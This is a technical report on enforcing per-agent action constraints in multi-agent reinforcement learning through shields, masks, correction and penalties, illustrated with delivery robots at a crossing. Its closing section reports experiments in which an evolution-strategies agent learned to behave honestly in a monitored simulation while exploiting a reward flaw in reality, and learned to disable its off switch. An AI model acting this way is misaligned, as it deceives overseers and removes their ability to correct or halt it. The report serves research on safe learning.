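# Observable policy constraints in multi-agent reinforcement learning: correcting, penalising and restricting actions

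## What the constraint is, and which agents it governs

An observable policy constraint is a rule that specifies which actions an artificial agent may take after each observation it might receive. The rule is "observable" because it depends only on what the agent sees or has seen so far, so the agent, or software running beside it, can apply the rule without hidden information. Such rules matter for agents that learn by trial and error, because trying out actions includes trying forbidden ones. They are harder to write and enforce when several agents act at once and each sees only part of what the others are doing.

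In the example used throughout this report, two delivery robots approach a crossing from different sides, and the crossing has room for only one of them. At every step, each robot chooses to go, wait or turn away. A robot that sees the crossing occupied may wait or turn away, but may not go. Before training, a robot in that position goes with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.3 and turns away with probability 0.1, so without intervention it breaks the rule more often than it follows it.

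### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by repeatedly interacting with an environment. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes the basic loop, in which the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment may then change its state, and it returns a single number, the reward. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the learned rule that turns observations into actions or probabilities of actions. For example, the figures 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are one row of the robot's policy. Learning adjusts these probabilities to increase the reward.

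The reward measures only how the chosen action turned out and doesn't identify the right one, so the agent has to try actions to learn their effects. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary agent explores at random and repeatedly executes undesired actions in the process.

What the agent tries to maximise is the expected return, which adds up rewards over time. If r_t is the reward at step t, the discounted return is

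r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 keeps the sum finite when the task has no natural end. Albrecht and colleagues give γ two equivalent readings. On one, 1 − γ is the chance that the process stops after any given step: a rover whose battery fails with probability 0.05 after each move has γ = 0.95. On the other, γ^t is the weight the agent attaches to a reward t steps away. Either way delay has a price. If a robot earns its reward on the far side of the crossing and γ is 0.95, each step of waiting takes 5 percent off the value of that reward, and learning will favour go unless some other consequence pushes back.

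### Several agents, each with a partial view

The standard model for a single agent that sees the full state of its environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. This model does not fit two robots with forward-facing sensors, because each sees only part of the environment. The standard model for a team that shares a reward while each member sees only its own observations is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it by nine components.

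| Symbol | Meaning | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of agents, n in number | two robots |
| S | the set of states, with a probability distribution over starting states | both robots' positions and headings |
| A_i | the actions open to agent i | go, wait, turn |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that joint action a leads from state s to state s′ | wheels may slip, so go sometimes fails |
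| R(s, a) | the reward the whole team receives | one robot's delivery counts for both |
| Ω_i | the observations agent i may receive | crossing free, crossing occupied |
| O(a, s′, o) | the probability of the joint observation o after a has led to s′ | a sensor may miss the other robot |
| H | the horizon, the number of steps until the end | the length of a shift |
| γ | the discount factor | 0.95 |

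A joint action is the combination of actions that all agents take at one step. Two robots with three actions each have nine possible joint actions, and ten such robots have 59,049. Each agent has its own local policy π_i, which gives the probability of each action given its history h_i of past actions and observations. The agents draw their actions separately, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the local probabilities.

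Researchers often drop the history and let a policy depend only on the latest observation. Amato warns that such "reactive" policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, although they do well in problems where the past adds no useful information. At the crossing, a robot needs memory to distinguish having just arrived from having faced an occupied crossing for ten steps, because it receives the same observation in both cases.

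The model assumes a shared reward for convenience, but the constraint does not need one. Albrecht and colleagues present the Dec-POMDP as the common-reward case of the partially observable stochastic game, a wider model in which each agent may have its own reward. A rule about what a robot may do when it sees an occupied crossing is the same whether the two robots work for one firm or for rivals.

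Most methods for such teams use centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own information. A common device is a centralised critic, a network that estimates expected return from all agents' observations while the policies learn and is not used after training. A robot can apply a rule that depends only on its own observation both in the simulator and in the warehouse. If a rule depends on the other robot's exact position, an engineer could enforce it perfectly during training, but the deployed robot may lack the information to apply it.

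### The definition and its relatives

For agent i, the constraint is a map

C_i : Ω_i → non-empty subsets of A_i

and C_i(o) is the permitted set at observation o. At the crossing, C_i(free) = {go, wait, turn} and C_i(occupied) = {wait, turn}. If the rule needs memory, the history h_i takes the place of the single observation. A violation is an executed action outside the permitted set. A policy complies on its own when it gives probability zero to every action outside C_i(o), at every observation the agent can meet.

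The permitted set must always contain at least one action, because the robot has to choose one at each step. Krasowski and colleagues note that "taking no action" normally counts as one of the actions, so a rule can forbid standing still like any other action.

Each C_i binds only agent i. Within a team, some agents may share a rule while others have different rules or none. For instance, in a team of a leader and followers, Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A MARL-based Approach for Easing MAS Organization Engineering* that a designer may forbid some agents to send orders and force others to send them. No C_i applies to a warehouse worker who walks over the crossing. A rule on the joint action, such as "never both go", is a different kind of constraint, because neither robot can tell from its own action whether the pair has broken it.

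"Observable policy constraint" is not a standard term. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) defines the nearest formal precedent, a non-deterministic policy, as a function that maps each state to a non-empty set of actions from which the agent may choose. The intended use was medical decision support, where a system would offer a doctor several treatments and guarantee a near-optimal result even if the doctor always picked the worst of them. This function has almost the same mathematical form as C_i, but there are two differences. It takes the full state as input, which a robot with a partial view does not have. Its sets also contain actions chosen for being good enough, whereas a constraint's sets contain the allowed actions, however poor some of them may be.

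The action mask, a list of permitted and forbidden actions, has a more practical origin. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, explain that standard models usually assume the same actions in every state, and that this uniformity suits graphics processors, which run one operation over the whole table of states and actions at once. Practitioners therefore kept the full table and multiplied it by an array of zeros and ones to cancel the invalid entries. A mask can encode a constraint, but it can equally encode the fact that a chess piece has no legal move to a certain square.

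A safety filter checks the policy's proposed actions before the machine executes them. The safety filter in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) replaces a proposed action with the nearest allowed one if the proposed action is not allowed. The paper also uses C(x) for a non-empty set of allowed actions in state x, but it requires every action in C(x) to lead to a state from which the system can continue operating safely. An observable policy constraint does not guarantee this, because its permitted sets contain whatever actions the rule's author chose.

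"Shield" has the least settled meaning of the related terms. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), roboticists use "runtime shielding" to mean an online filter that minimally changes or overrides a controller's action, while in formal methods a shield may be a controller that engineers derive from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. The narrower, formal sense is more useful for learning agents. In this sense, engineers compute the shield from a model and a formal rule, so that every action it lets through keeps future compliance possible. An agent's role is also similar to a constraint. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) models a role partly as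 a map from the agent's history and current observation to a set of expected actions.

Constrained Markov decision processes are less closely related to C_i than their name suggests. Reboul and colleagues observe that work on them concerns expected costs. Under a constraint of that kind, such as an average of at most one forbidden entry per hundred crossings, a robot could still occasionally drive into an occupied crossing, whereas C_i rules out every such entry.

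### Where enforcement enters the loop

Defining C_i does not by itself change the robot's behaviour. To have an effect, the constraint must be applied at one or more of three points in the robot's loop of observation, choice, execution and learning. Suppose the robot has just seen that the crossing is occupied.

- Restricted sampling acts before the choice: go receives probability zero, and the robot draws from wait and turn alone.
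- Correction acts between choice and execution: the policy draws go, and an outside component sends wait to the motors instead.
- A penalty acts on learning: the robot chooses go and executes it, and the training algorithm records the reward minus a fixed amount.

Krasowski and colleagues sort methods in much the same way. They divide correction into replacement, which can substitute an action unrelated to the original, and projection, which substitutes the nearest permitted action. They treat the penalty both as something a designer can add to any of the other methods and as a method on its own, with much weaker guarantees.

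A penalty comes after the action, so a robot under a penalty alone can break the rule while it learns. If the untrained robot has a 0.6 chance of choosing go and its policy is not updated in between, it has a 99 percent chance of at least one violation in its first five sightings of an occupied crossing. Restricted sampling and correction both prevent the first violation, provided that the component applying them has access to the permitted set when the robot acts.

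### Compliance, safe outcomes and learned compliance

After the robots have worked for a day under one of these arrangements, an engineer might ask whether the constraint worked. That could mean that every executed action complied, that nothing bad happened, or that the robots would have behaved the same way with the enforcement switched off. One of these can easily be true while another is false.

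Compliance is the simplest to check. The engineer takes the log of each robot's observations and executed actions and compares every action with C_i(o). The check doesn't depend on where the other robot was or what it did next.

Obeying the constraint does not guarantee a safe outcome, because the outcome also depends on the rest of the world. Suppose both robots arrive at an empty crossing. Each sees that it is free, so each is allowed to enter. If each enters independently with probability 0.6, both enter in 36 percent of such meetings and collide, although neither has violated its constraint. A robot can also violate its constraint without causing harm, for example by driving in just as the other pulls out.

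*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an experiment with an agent that can slip into lava in a grid world. The paper's software computes the risk of every action in every state and, at each training step, gives the agent a mask that prevents it from executing actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, a small number of safety failures still occurred, presumably because the allowed actions still carried some risk. An agent without the mask reached a reasonable reward but kept failing throughout training, so good task performance is poor evidence of safety.

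Krasowski and colleagues give a condition under which compliance is sufficient for safety. A checking function must approve an action only if every state that might follow is safe and still offers at least one approved action. If the agent starts in a state that has an approved action and takes only approved ones, then by induction every later state is safe until the episode ends. Nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the condition, because the check needs a model that covers everything safety-relevant that the real system might do, including the actions of other agents. They also report that engineers often settle for "legal" safety in practice, which leaves out harm that other agents cause and that the agent could not have avoided. At the crossing, a robot would then count as safe even if a careless forklift hit it, provided the robot could not have avoided the collision.

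Learned compliance is about whether the policy complies on its own. With perfect correction, every action the untrained robot executes complies, but its policy still picks go six times in ten. Training under correction may not change this, because the robot may never experience what go would have led to. Cao and Borrelli conclude that when a system trains with a shield in the loop, the guarantee covers the filtered actions but not the unfiltered policy, so the shield has to stay in place at deployment.

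Researchers differ on whether that is a defect. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can train without accounting for the filter and still, in the limit, match the best performance possible under the safety constraints, as long as the filter prevents every safety failure and restricts the agent no more than necessary. On this view, the policy need not comply by itself. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the same filter in training and deployment, and the robots learn tactics that avoid triggering it. Cao and Borrelli object that a policy that has learned to choose bad actions makes the filter intervene often or forcefully, and that the resulting behaviour can be far from what anyone intended.

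Their alternative is to train the policy to comply and then remove the filter. They use imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy demonstrations rather than maximise reward, and they alternate each copying step with a block of steps that pull the network's actions towards the allowed set. On a simulated racing task with no filter at run time, 1 percent of episodes had a violation, compared with 15 percent under plain imitation, and lap times were about the same. Their convergence proof covers only the states in the training data, and they report that its conditions do not hold in the racing task. The 1 percent figure therefore does not bound the violation rate on another track.

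## Writing a rule as sets of permitted actions

The simplest way to write C_i is as a table with one row per observation, listing the permitted actions in each row. Two rows are enough for the robots at the crossing. But a robot with twenty yes-or-no sensor readings has about a million possible observations, so in practice an engineer writes a few tests ("if the crossing sensor is on, remove go") and lets software fill in the rows.

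The table also needs an entry for observations that nobody foresaw, such as a sensor fault or a pallet blocking the way. Permitting every action in these cases keeps the robot moving but suspends the rule. The engineer cannot forbid every action either, because each permitted set must contain at least one action. A common compromise is a default action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) suggests braking or landing for a drone that has left the states in which its software can guarantee safety. No default suits every situation, however, because waiting, for example, is a bad choice in a place where the robot must not stop.

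### Rules about sequences

Many rules depend on what has already happened. Suppose the last stretch before the crossing is a lane between shelves, too narrow to turn in. A robot that stops there blocks other traffic, so a robot may wait in the lane for one step but not for two in a row. Whether it may wait now depends on its previous action, which the current observation does not contain.

An engineer can state this rule in linear temporal logic, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

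G((lane ∧ wait) → X ¬wait)

Software can then translate the formula into a finite automaton, a device that keeps track of the past by moving between a limited number of states. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define a safety automaton by five components:

- a finite set Q of states
- a starting state q_0
- an alphabet Σ, here the possible pairs of observation and action
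- a transition function δ, which gives the next state from the current state and the latest pair
- a set F of safe states, which the automaton must never leave

The lane rule needs three states: "clear", "waited" and "broken". Waiting in the lane moves the automaton from "clear" to "waited", a second wait moves it to "broken", and any other action returns it from "waited" to "clear". The definition in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) also forbids transitions from an unsafe state to a safe one, so the automaton cannot leave "broken" once it gets there.

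This construction works for a rule if every breach of it shows up after finitely many steps. "Never wait twice" is such a rule, but a duty to deliver the parcel eventually is not, because after any number of steps the robot could still deliver it.

The permitted set now depends on the automaton's state q as well as on the observation, so it becomes C(o, q). The state q summarises only the part of the history h_i that the rule needs, and software updates it after every step. For a robot with a partial view, this works only if the automaton's inputs are the robot's own observations and actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also assume that the learning algorithm can take q as an input. Without q, wait would be permitted at one moment and forbidden at the next, with nothing in the robot's input to explain the difference.

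Alechina and Logan's lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields* gives the size of the automaton as double exponential in the length of the formula. If a formula of length n needs 2^(2^n) states, a formula of length 4 needs 65,536. This is the worst case, and short rules often need far fewer states.

### Dead ends and the backward computation

Together, the rules for the crossing and the lane give the sets of permitted actions below. The action go takes a robot from the open floor into the lane, and from the lane over the crossing to open floor on the far side. To keep the example small, we assume that go always succeeds.

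| Situation | Crossing free | Crossing occupied |
|---|---|---|
| On the open floor | go, wait, turn | wait, turn |
| In the lane, has not just waited | go, wait | wait |
| In the lane, has just waited | go | none |

The last cell is empty. A robot that waits in the lane at a free crossing obeys every rule, but if the other robot then drives onto the crossing, the first robot may not go, may not wait again and has no room to turn. The rules already forbid all three actions at that point, so the engineer has to remove the earlier action that led there.

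Finding that action means working backwards from the trap, using a model of what may happen next. This example assumes that the other robot clears the crossing in one step and that nothing follows directly behind it, so the crossing is never occupied at two successive steps. The situation "has just waited" then covers two cases. A robot that waited at an occupied crossing will find it free now, but one that waited at a free crossing may find it occupied.

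1. Start with all four situations in which the robot has not yet broken a rule: on the open floor, newly in the lane, waited at a free crossing, and waited at an occupied crossing.
2. Delete every situation in which some possible observation leaves the robot without a permitted action that surely leads to a situation still on the list. This deletes "waited at a free crossing", because the crossing may now be occupied. The other three stay.
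3. Repeat with the shorter list. A robot newly in the lane can no longer safely wait at a free crossing, but it can go, so its situation stays. Nothing changes in this round, and the deletions stop.
4. Go through the surviving situations once more and permit only the actions that lead to a survivor.

The result differs from the original table in one place. A robot that has just entered the lane and finds the crossing free must now *go*, because the last step removed *wait*, though a cautious engineer might well have thought *wait* was safer.

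In general, let W_0 be the set of all states in which no violation has occurred. Each round computes

W_(k+1) = the states g in W_k such that, for every observation o possible in g, some action a has δ(g, o, a) in W_k

δ combines the automaton's transitions with those of the model. The process must end, because there are finitely many states and every round but the last deletes at least one. The remaining set W is a fixed point, so another round would leave it unchanged. The new permitted set at g and o contains every action a for which δ(g, o, a) lies in W. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the computation takes time proportional to the size of the graph of states and transitions.

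Alshiekh and colleagues brought this procedure into reinforcement learning under the name shield synthesis, building on earlier work that attached shields to other reactive systems. They describe it as a game in which the environment picks an observation, the agent picks an action, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. W is then the set of states from which the agent can always win. They prove that the resulting shield always leaves the agent at least one action, because every state in W has an action that stays in W for each possible observation. They also prove that the shield forbids no more than necessary, because each action it removes would, in some environment that fits the model, risk a later violation however the agent behaves afterwards.

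Their example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, consumers draw off between 0 and 1, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. Combining the rule with a model of the tank gives a game with 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. This limit, which the rule does not state, follows from the tank's inflow and the valve's timing. Three seconds of maximum inflow add 6 litres, which would fill a tank that already holds 94.

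### What the model must get right

The model has to cover everything that the real environment might do. It may also include behaviour that never occurs, which restricts the agent more than necessary but does not make it less safe. A worst-case model needs no probabilities or rewards, and it can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, such as where the parcels are going.

A cautious model can prevent a robot from doing useful work. Suppose the model assumes that the other robot might break down on the crossing. A robot that has waited at an occupied crossing may then find it still occupied, so the first round deletes both of the "waited" situations. The second round deletes "newly in the lane", because a robot there may face an occupied crossing and could only wait. Only the open floor remains, with wait and turn as its permitted actions. The robot never breaks a rule, but it can't deliver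 anything across the crossing. In other problems the computation also deletes the starting state, so no shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement in that case, if the application allows it.

Other agents are the hardest part of the environment to model. Unless the robots can rely on promises about each other's behaviour, the safest assumption is that the others will do whatever is worst. Könighofer and colleagues made this assumption for a delivery drone sharing a small grid with a second drone, which they modelled as trying to cause a collision. The shielded drone never broke the safety rule, even during training. A drone without a shield also learned to avoid collisions eventually, but it took far longer and crashed many times while learning.

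An observation that doesn't fit the model raises the same problem as the unforeseen table row. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model, so they count any departure from it as a win for the agent. The shield then permits every action from that point on. Alechina and Logan call this choice debatable, and it seems a poor default for a warehouse robot. The robot probably needs more caution once its surroundings have stopped fitting the model.

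If a worst-case model forbids too many actions, a mask can use probabilities instead. The masks in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* permit an action if its risk is within a threshold. Risk here is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent acts as safely as possible after that action. If no action qualifies, the software permits those with the lowest risk, even though their risk exceeds the threshold, so the set is never empty.

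Risk can add up even when the threshold holds at every step. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the probability of failure within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and a policy can meet this limit by taking a risky action B at most once. Their shield permits B at every step because the agent could still act safely afterwards. An agent that takes B every time therefore exceeds the limit, although each of its actions was in the permitted set.

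Allowing some risk can still improve learning and reward. In a second drone experiment, wind had a 5 percent chance of pushing the drone off course in each grid cell. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to take a long detour around a building. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone learned faster and received more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

The model must also be small enough to compute with. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*, study agents that collect flags in rooms watched by cameras. The problem grows from about 15,000 states with one agent to about 820 million with three, so their software automatically builds a smaller, abstract model. An engineer supplies little more than the room layout and bounds on each camera's chance of detecting an agent.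 The software uses the highest detection probabilities for safety checks.

### Continuous states and actions

When actions are speeds or steering angles, software cannot list the states and delete them one at a time. Control engineers instead use a controlled invariant set, which is a set Ω of states such that, from every state in Ω, at least one control input keeps the system in Ω under any disturbance the model allows. The set of states left after the backward computation has the same property. The permitted inputs at a given state are those that keep the system in Ω, and Cao and Borrelli require the same of their allowed actions.

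For a robot that can brake at b metres per second squared, Ω could contain every combination of speed v and distance d to an occupied crossing for which

v² / (2b) ≤ d

With b = 1, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop. At 1.5 metres from the crossing, it has already left Ω, although it has not yet broken any rule.

This formula is easy to write because the physics of braking is simple. For systems without a known formula, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes such sets from recorded behaviour, using a cautious version of the backward computation. The learning agent starts inside a set that its designers already trust. At each update, the software proposes a new set, which replaces the current one only if it passes a test on separate data. Testing a set on the same data used to propose it would make it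 look safer than it is.

### Permitted sets that software learns

A learned model can also produce the permitted actions. In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) start from a feasibility model, a function that indicates whether an action, followed by the best possible behaviour, avoids every violation. They then train a network to generate feasible actions from the state and a control value z. Varying z should produce every feasible action. For instance, if the feasible speeds at some moment lie between 0 and 0.4 metres per second, one end of z's range might produce 0 and the other end 0.4. A second network, trained on the task itself, chooses only z, so it only has to learn to pick a good action from the feasible ones.

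Theile and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm among obstacles, using an exact feasibility model, and on a path-planning task, using an approximate one. It did better than projection and than methods that learn a penalty for violations, especially when the feasibility model was approximate. They say they do not aim to guarantee compliance. The generator can make mistakes, so an engineer who needs every action to comply would still have to check its output.

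Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *ProSh*, dispense with a given model altogether. A network called a cost critic learns to estimate the lowest expected cost still achievable after each action, and the agent carries a budget of expected cost. When the policy's planned mix of actions would exceed the budget, the shield shifts probability towards the action with the lowest estimated cost. The expected cost then stays below

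x_0 + 2Δ / (1 − γ_c)

where x_0 is the starting budget, Δ is the critic's largest error and γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With γ_c = 0.99, an error of 0.01 can add 2 units to the expected cost. If driving into an occupied crossing costs one unit, the bound would allow about two additional entries, ignoring the discount. This is a limit on average cost and much weaker than a permitted set, although it may be the best available guarantee when nobody can write down a model.

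### Withholding actions from self-interested agents

The actions excluded from the permitted set so far either break a rule or lead to a state where the agent would have to break one. Another possible reason to exclude an action is that every agent does worse when all agents are allowed to use it.

Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues, in *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, study platforms such as electronic markets, where the operator neither controls the participants nor knows their goals. They add a central component, the governance, that gives each agent a non-empty set of allowed actions at every step. Unlike C_i, this set may depend on the full system state as well as on the agent's observation. The governance is a reinforcement learner that can begin by allowing every action and then adjusts the sets to increase a reward that measures the operator's objective.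 Two agents with the same observation at the same step receive the same set.

The researchers measure the degree of restriction as the share of actions that the governance forbids. If a robot at an occupied crossing has three actions and one is forbidden, the degree of restriction is one third. In their experiments, the learned restrictions served the operator's objective better than either leaving the agents unrestricted or dictating every action. The governance learned to allow several actions most of the time, although it was not required to leave the agents any freedom.

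*Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024) mainly illustrates why this can work with Braess's paradox, in which closing a road can speed up traffic for everyone. Suppose forty robots have to cross a warehouse and each picks its own fastest route. Each of the two routes combines a wide aisle, which always takes 45 seconds, with a narrow aisle, which takes one second for every robot that uses it. One route starts with its narrow aisle, and the other ends with its narrow aisle. The robots split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 seconds.

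Now the site opens a door that leads directly from the end of the first narrow aisle to the start of the second. A narrow aisle never takes more than 40 seconds, so it is always faster than a wide one, and every robot uses both narrow aisles. Each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 seconds. No robot can shorten its trip by changing route alone, because switching back to a wide aisle would take it 85 seconds. Removing "use the door" from every robot's permitted set saves each robot 15 seconds per trip.

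The operator could instead charge a toll for the door. Oesterle objects that tolls work only if the agents respond to them in roughly comparable ways and the operator can keep raising them until behaviour changes. A restriction needs neither condition, but the operator must have the power to impose it and be able to find a good one. Oesterle does not expect an efficient way to find good restrictions in general, because the agents keep changing their behaviour in response.

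### Preventing a breach or punishing it

The choice between preventing a breach and punishing it is familiar in research on norms, the rules that govern artificial societies of agents. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, call the first option regimentation, while the second leaves the breach possible but responds with a sanction. In their example of computer chess, a player cannot move a rook like a bishop, because the program accepts no such move. At a board with a flawless referee, the player can make the illegal move but will always be punished, and might make it on purpose to distract the opponent. With an ordinary referee, the move may also go unnoticed.

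Restricted sampling corresponds to the computer version, since the agent cannot choose a forbidden action. A penalty corresponds to the flawless referee, at least during training, when the algorithm can detect every forbidden choice and subtract from the reward each time. Correction also prevents the breach, but the agent can still attempt it. Grossi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in a platform called AMELI, where a "governor" attached to each agent lets only allowed actions through. Correction also replaces the blocked action with another.

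A sanction works only if it matters to the agent. Grossi and colleagues point out that simple agents have no concept of a sanction and treat it as just another effect of the action. This is true of a reinforcement learner, because the penalty is added to the same total as the reward for a delivery, and a large enough delivery reward can outweigh it. An engineer who trains the robots knows that they respond to reward and can set the penalty accordingly, but the operator of an open platform usually knows much less about the agents that join it.

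Preventing breaches also has drawbacks. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service in which the carrier has to wait while each recipient opens the parcel and confirms that it is intact. Nobody would receive a damaged parcel, but every delivery would be slow. They expect most institutions to prevent breaches of a few norms and sanction breaches of the rest. The same mixture would solve the problem in the lane. If the site prevents robots from entering an occupied crossing but only penalises them for waiting twice, a robot in the lane always has a permitted action. It can then use the lane even if the other robot might break down on the crossing, and the largest penalty it can receive is the one for a long wait.

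## Correcting a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it

Under correction, the policy may propose any action, and an outside component steps in only if the proposal breaks the rule. Each step of the robot's loop then runs as follows:

1. The robot receives observation o, and its policy proposes an action a.
2. A checker tests whether a is in C(o).
3. If it is, the robot executes a. Otherwise the robot executes a replacement b, which a fixed procedure picks from C(o).
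4. The training software stores a record of the step, and the learning algorithm later uses such records to adjust the policy.

The checker and the replacement procedure together form a safeguard. The engineer has to decide which permitted action b should replace a, and whether the record should contain a or b, because C(o) doesn't determine either. These decisions don't affect compliance, but they can greatly affect what the robot learns.

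### Choosing the replacement

The simplest replacement is a fixed default. If the default at an occupied crossing is to wait, the 0.6 probability of going passes to waiting, so the robot waits with probability 0.9 and turns away with probability 0.1. Another option is to choose among the permitted actions with equal probability, in which case half of the 0.6 passes to waiting and half to turning away.

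| At an occupied crossing | go | wait | turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's proposals | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Executed, with wait as the default | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Executed, with a random permitted action | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A default action is predictable and takes little computation. Krasowski and colleagues note that it can come from a separate fail-safe controller or human feedback, and that it is the only workable choice when there is too little time to compute the whole set of permitted actions. Choosing a replacement at random requires the whole set. This gives the robot more varied experience, but at the crossing it sends the robot away four times in ten, although the policy proposes this only one time in ten.

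Projection picks the permitted action nearest to the proposed one:

P(o, a) = the action b in C(o) for which ‖b − a‖² is smallest

Here ‖b − a‖ is the straight-line distance between the two actions. Suppose the robots choose a speed instead of go or wait, and the rule near an occupied crossing permits at most 0.4 metres per second. A proposal of 0.7 becomes 0.4, and a proposal of 0.3 stays as it is. Projection changes the proposal as little as the rule allows, so every corrected speed is exactly at the limit. If the engineer has set the limit slightly too high, a robot under projection will drive too fast far more often than one that stops by default.

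Projection also needs a sensible distance between actions. Krasowski and colleagues point out that there may be none when actions are discrete. For example, it is hard to say whether "wait" or "turn" is closer to "go". If the engineer declares "wait" to be closer, projection becomes a fixed default. With continuous actions, a gap in the permitted set causes another problem. A robot that must steer at least 10 degrees left or right around a pallet has two equally near replacements for "straight ahead", and a tiny change in the proposed action can switch the robot from one side to the other. This cannot happen if the set is convex, meaning it contains every point on the line between any two of its members, because the nearest point is then unique.

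Software can combine the check and the projection in one calculation. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) do this with a filter for a small drone in *Safety Filtering While Training*. At every step, the filter searches for a plan of the next 20 control inputs that keeps the drone within its limits under any disturbance up to a known size. The plan must end in a controlled invariant set, where a simple backup controller can take over. The filter chooses the plan whose first input is nearest to the policy's proposal and sends only that input to the rotors. Designers don't have to write down the permitted set in advance, but the filter must solve an optimisation problem 50 times a second.

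### Redirecting probability for a whole team

Whichever replacement the engineer chooses, correction moves the probability of each forbidden action to permitted ones. Dong (2025), in *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments*, proves that this is enough to make a team comply. Dong's setting is reinsurance, where agents built on language models jointly price contracts, and solvency rules and regulations make some of their joint actions infeasible. In each situation, the lemma's construction moves the probability that an arbitrary joint policy assigns to every infeasible joint action to the closest feasible one, using a fixed rule to break ties. Every step the team takes is then feasible with probability one.

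The proof requires every state to have at least one feasible joint action, because otherwise there is no action to which the probability of the forbidden ones can be moved. Correction therefore cannot get a robot out of a dead end such as the one in the lane.

The safeguard never alters a feasible proposal, which is all that compliance requires. Dong's stronger claim, that feasible actions keep their original probabilities, is false for any action that receives redirected probability, such as wait, which rises from 0.3 to 0.9.

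The lemma applies to joint actions, so it assumes a central checker that sees every proposed action before any agent acts. If both robots propose go at an empty crossing, "the first goes and the second waits" and "the first waits and the second goes" are equally close to the proposal, and the tie-breaking rule picks one. A robot that applies only its own C_i cannot make this choice, and two robots that correct their actions separately may make conflicting corrections.

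### Recording the proposed or the executed action

When the safeguard has replaced go with wait, the software could record either action. The consequences are easiest to see with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return for each pair of observation and action and favours the action with the highest entry. Suppose crossing earns 10, turning away is worth 6, the other robot always clears the crossing in one step, and the discount factor is 0.95. Waiting at an occupied crossing and then going is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

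If the record contains the proposed action, the entry for go also converges to 9.5, because each proposal of go led to a wait. The robot learns correctly that turning away is worse, but it has no reason to prefer wait to go. If the record contains the executed action, the entry for wait converges to 9.5 and the entry for go keeps its starting value, because the robot never executes go at an occupied crossing. If the table starts at 0, the robot therefore settles on wait. If engineers start it at 20, as they sometimes do to make an agent try everything, the robot keeps proposing go and the safeguard has to intervene every time. Q-learning also uses the false 20 to update the values of earlier actions that lead to an occupied crossing.

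In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove that Q-learning on executed actions converges to the policy that would be best if nobody modified any actions, as long as the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who overrides the robot only occasionally leaves that condition intact, so the robot eventually learns the true return of *go* and proposes it whenever that return is the highest. A safeguard that blocks every forbidden action breaks the condition, so the theorem no longer covers the Q-values of those actions.

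Langlois and Everitt see an advantage in an agent that ignores corrections, since it has no incentive to defeat the safeguard. In one experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. In reality, honest work earns 2 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3. Before any real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation, and if it exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the real action with an abort that carries a penalty of 3. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw in reality, and the supervisor caught it. Evolution strategies, which vary the whole policy and keep the versions that earn the most, learned to work honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. In another test, evolution strategies learned to disable an off switch that could halt the agent, while Q-learning left the switch alone.

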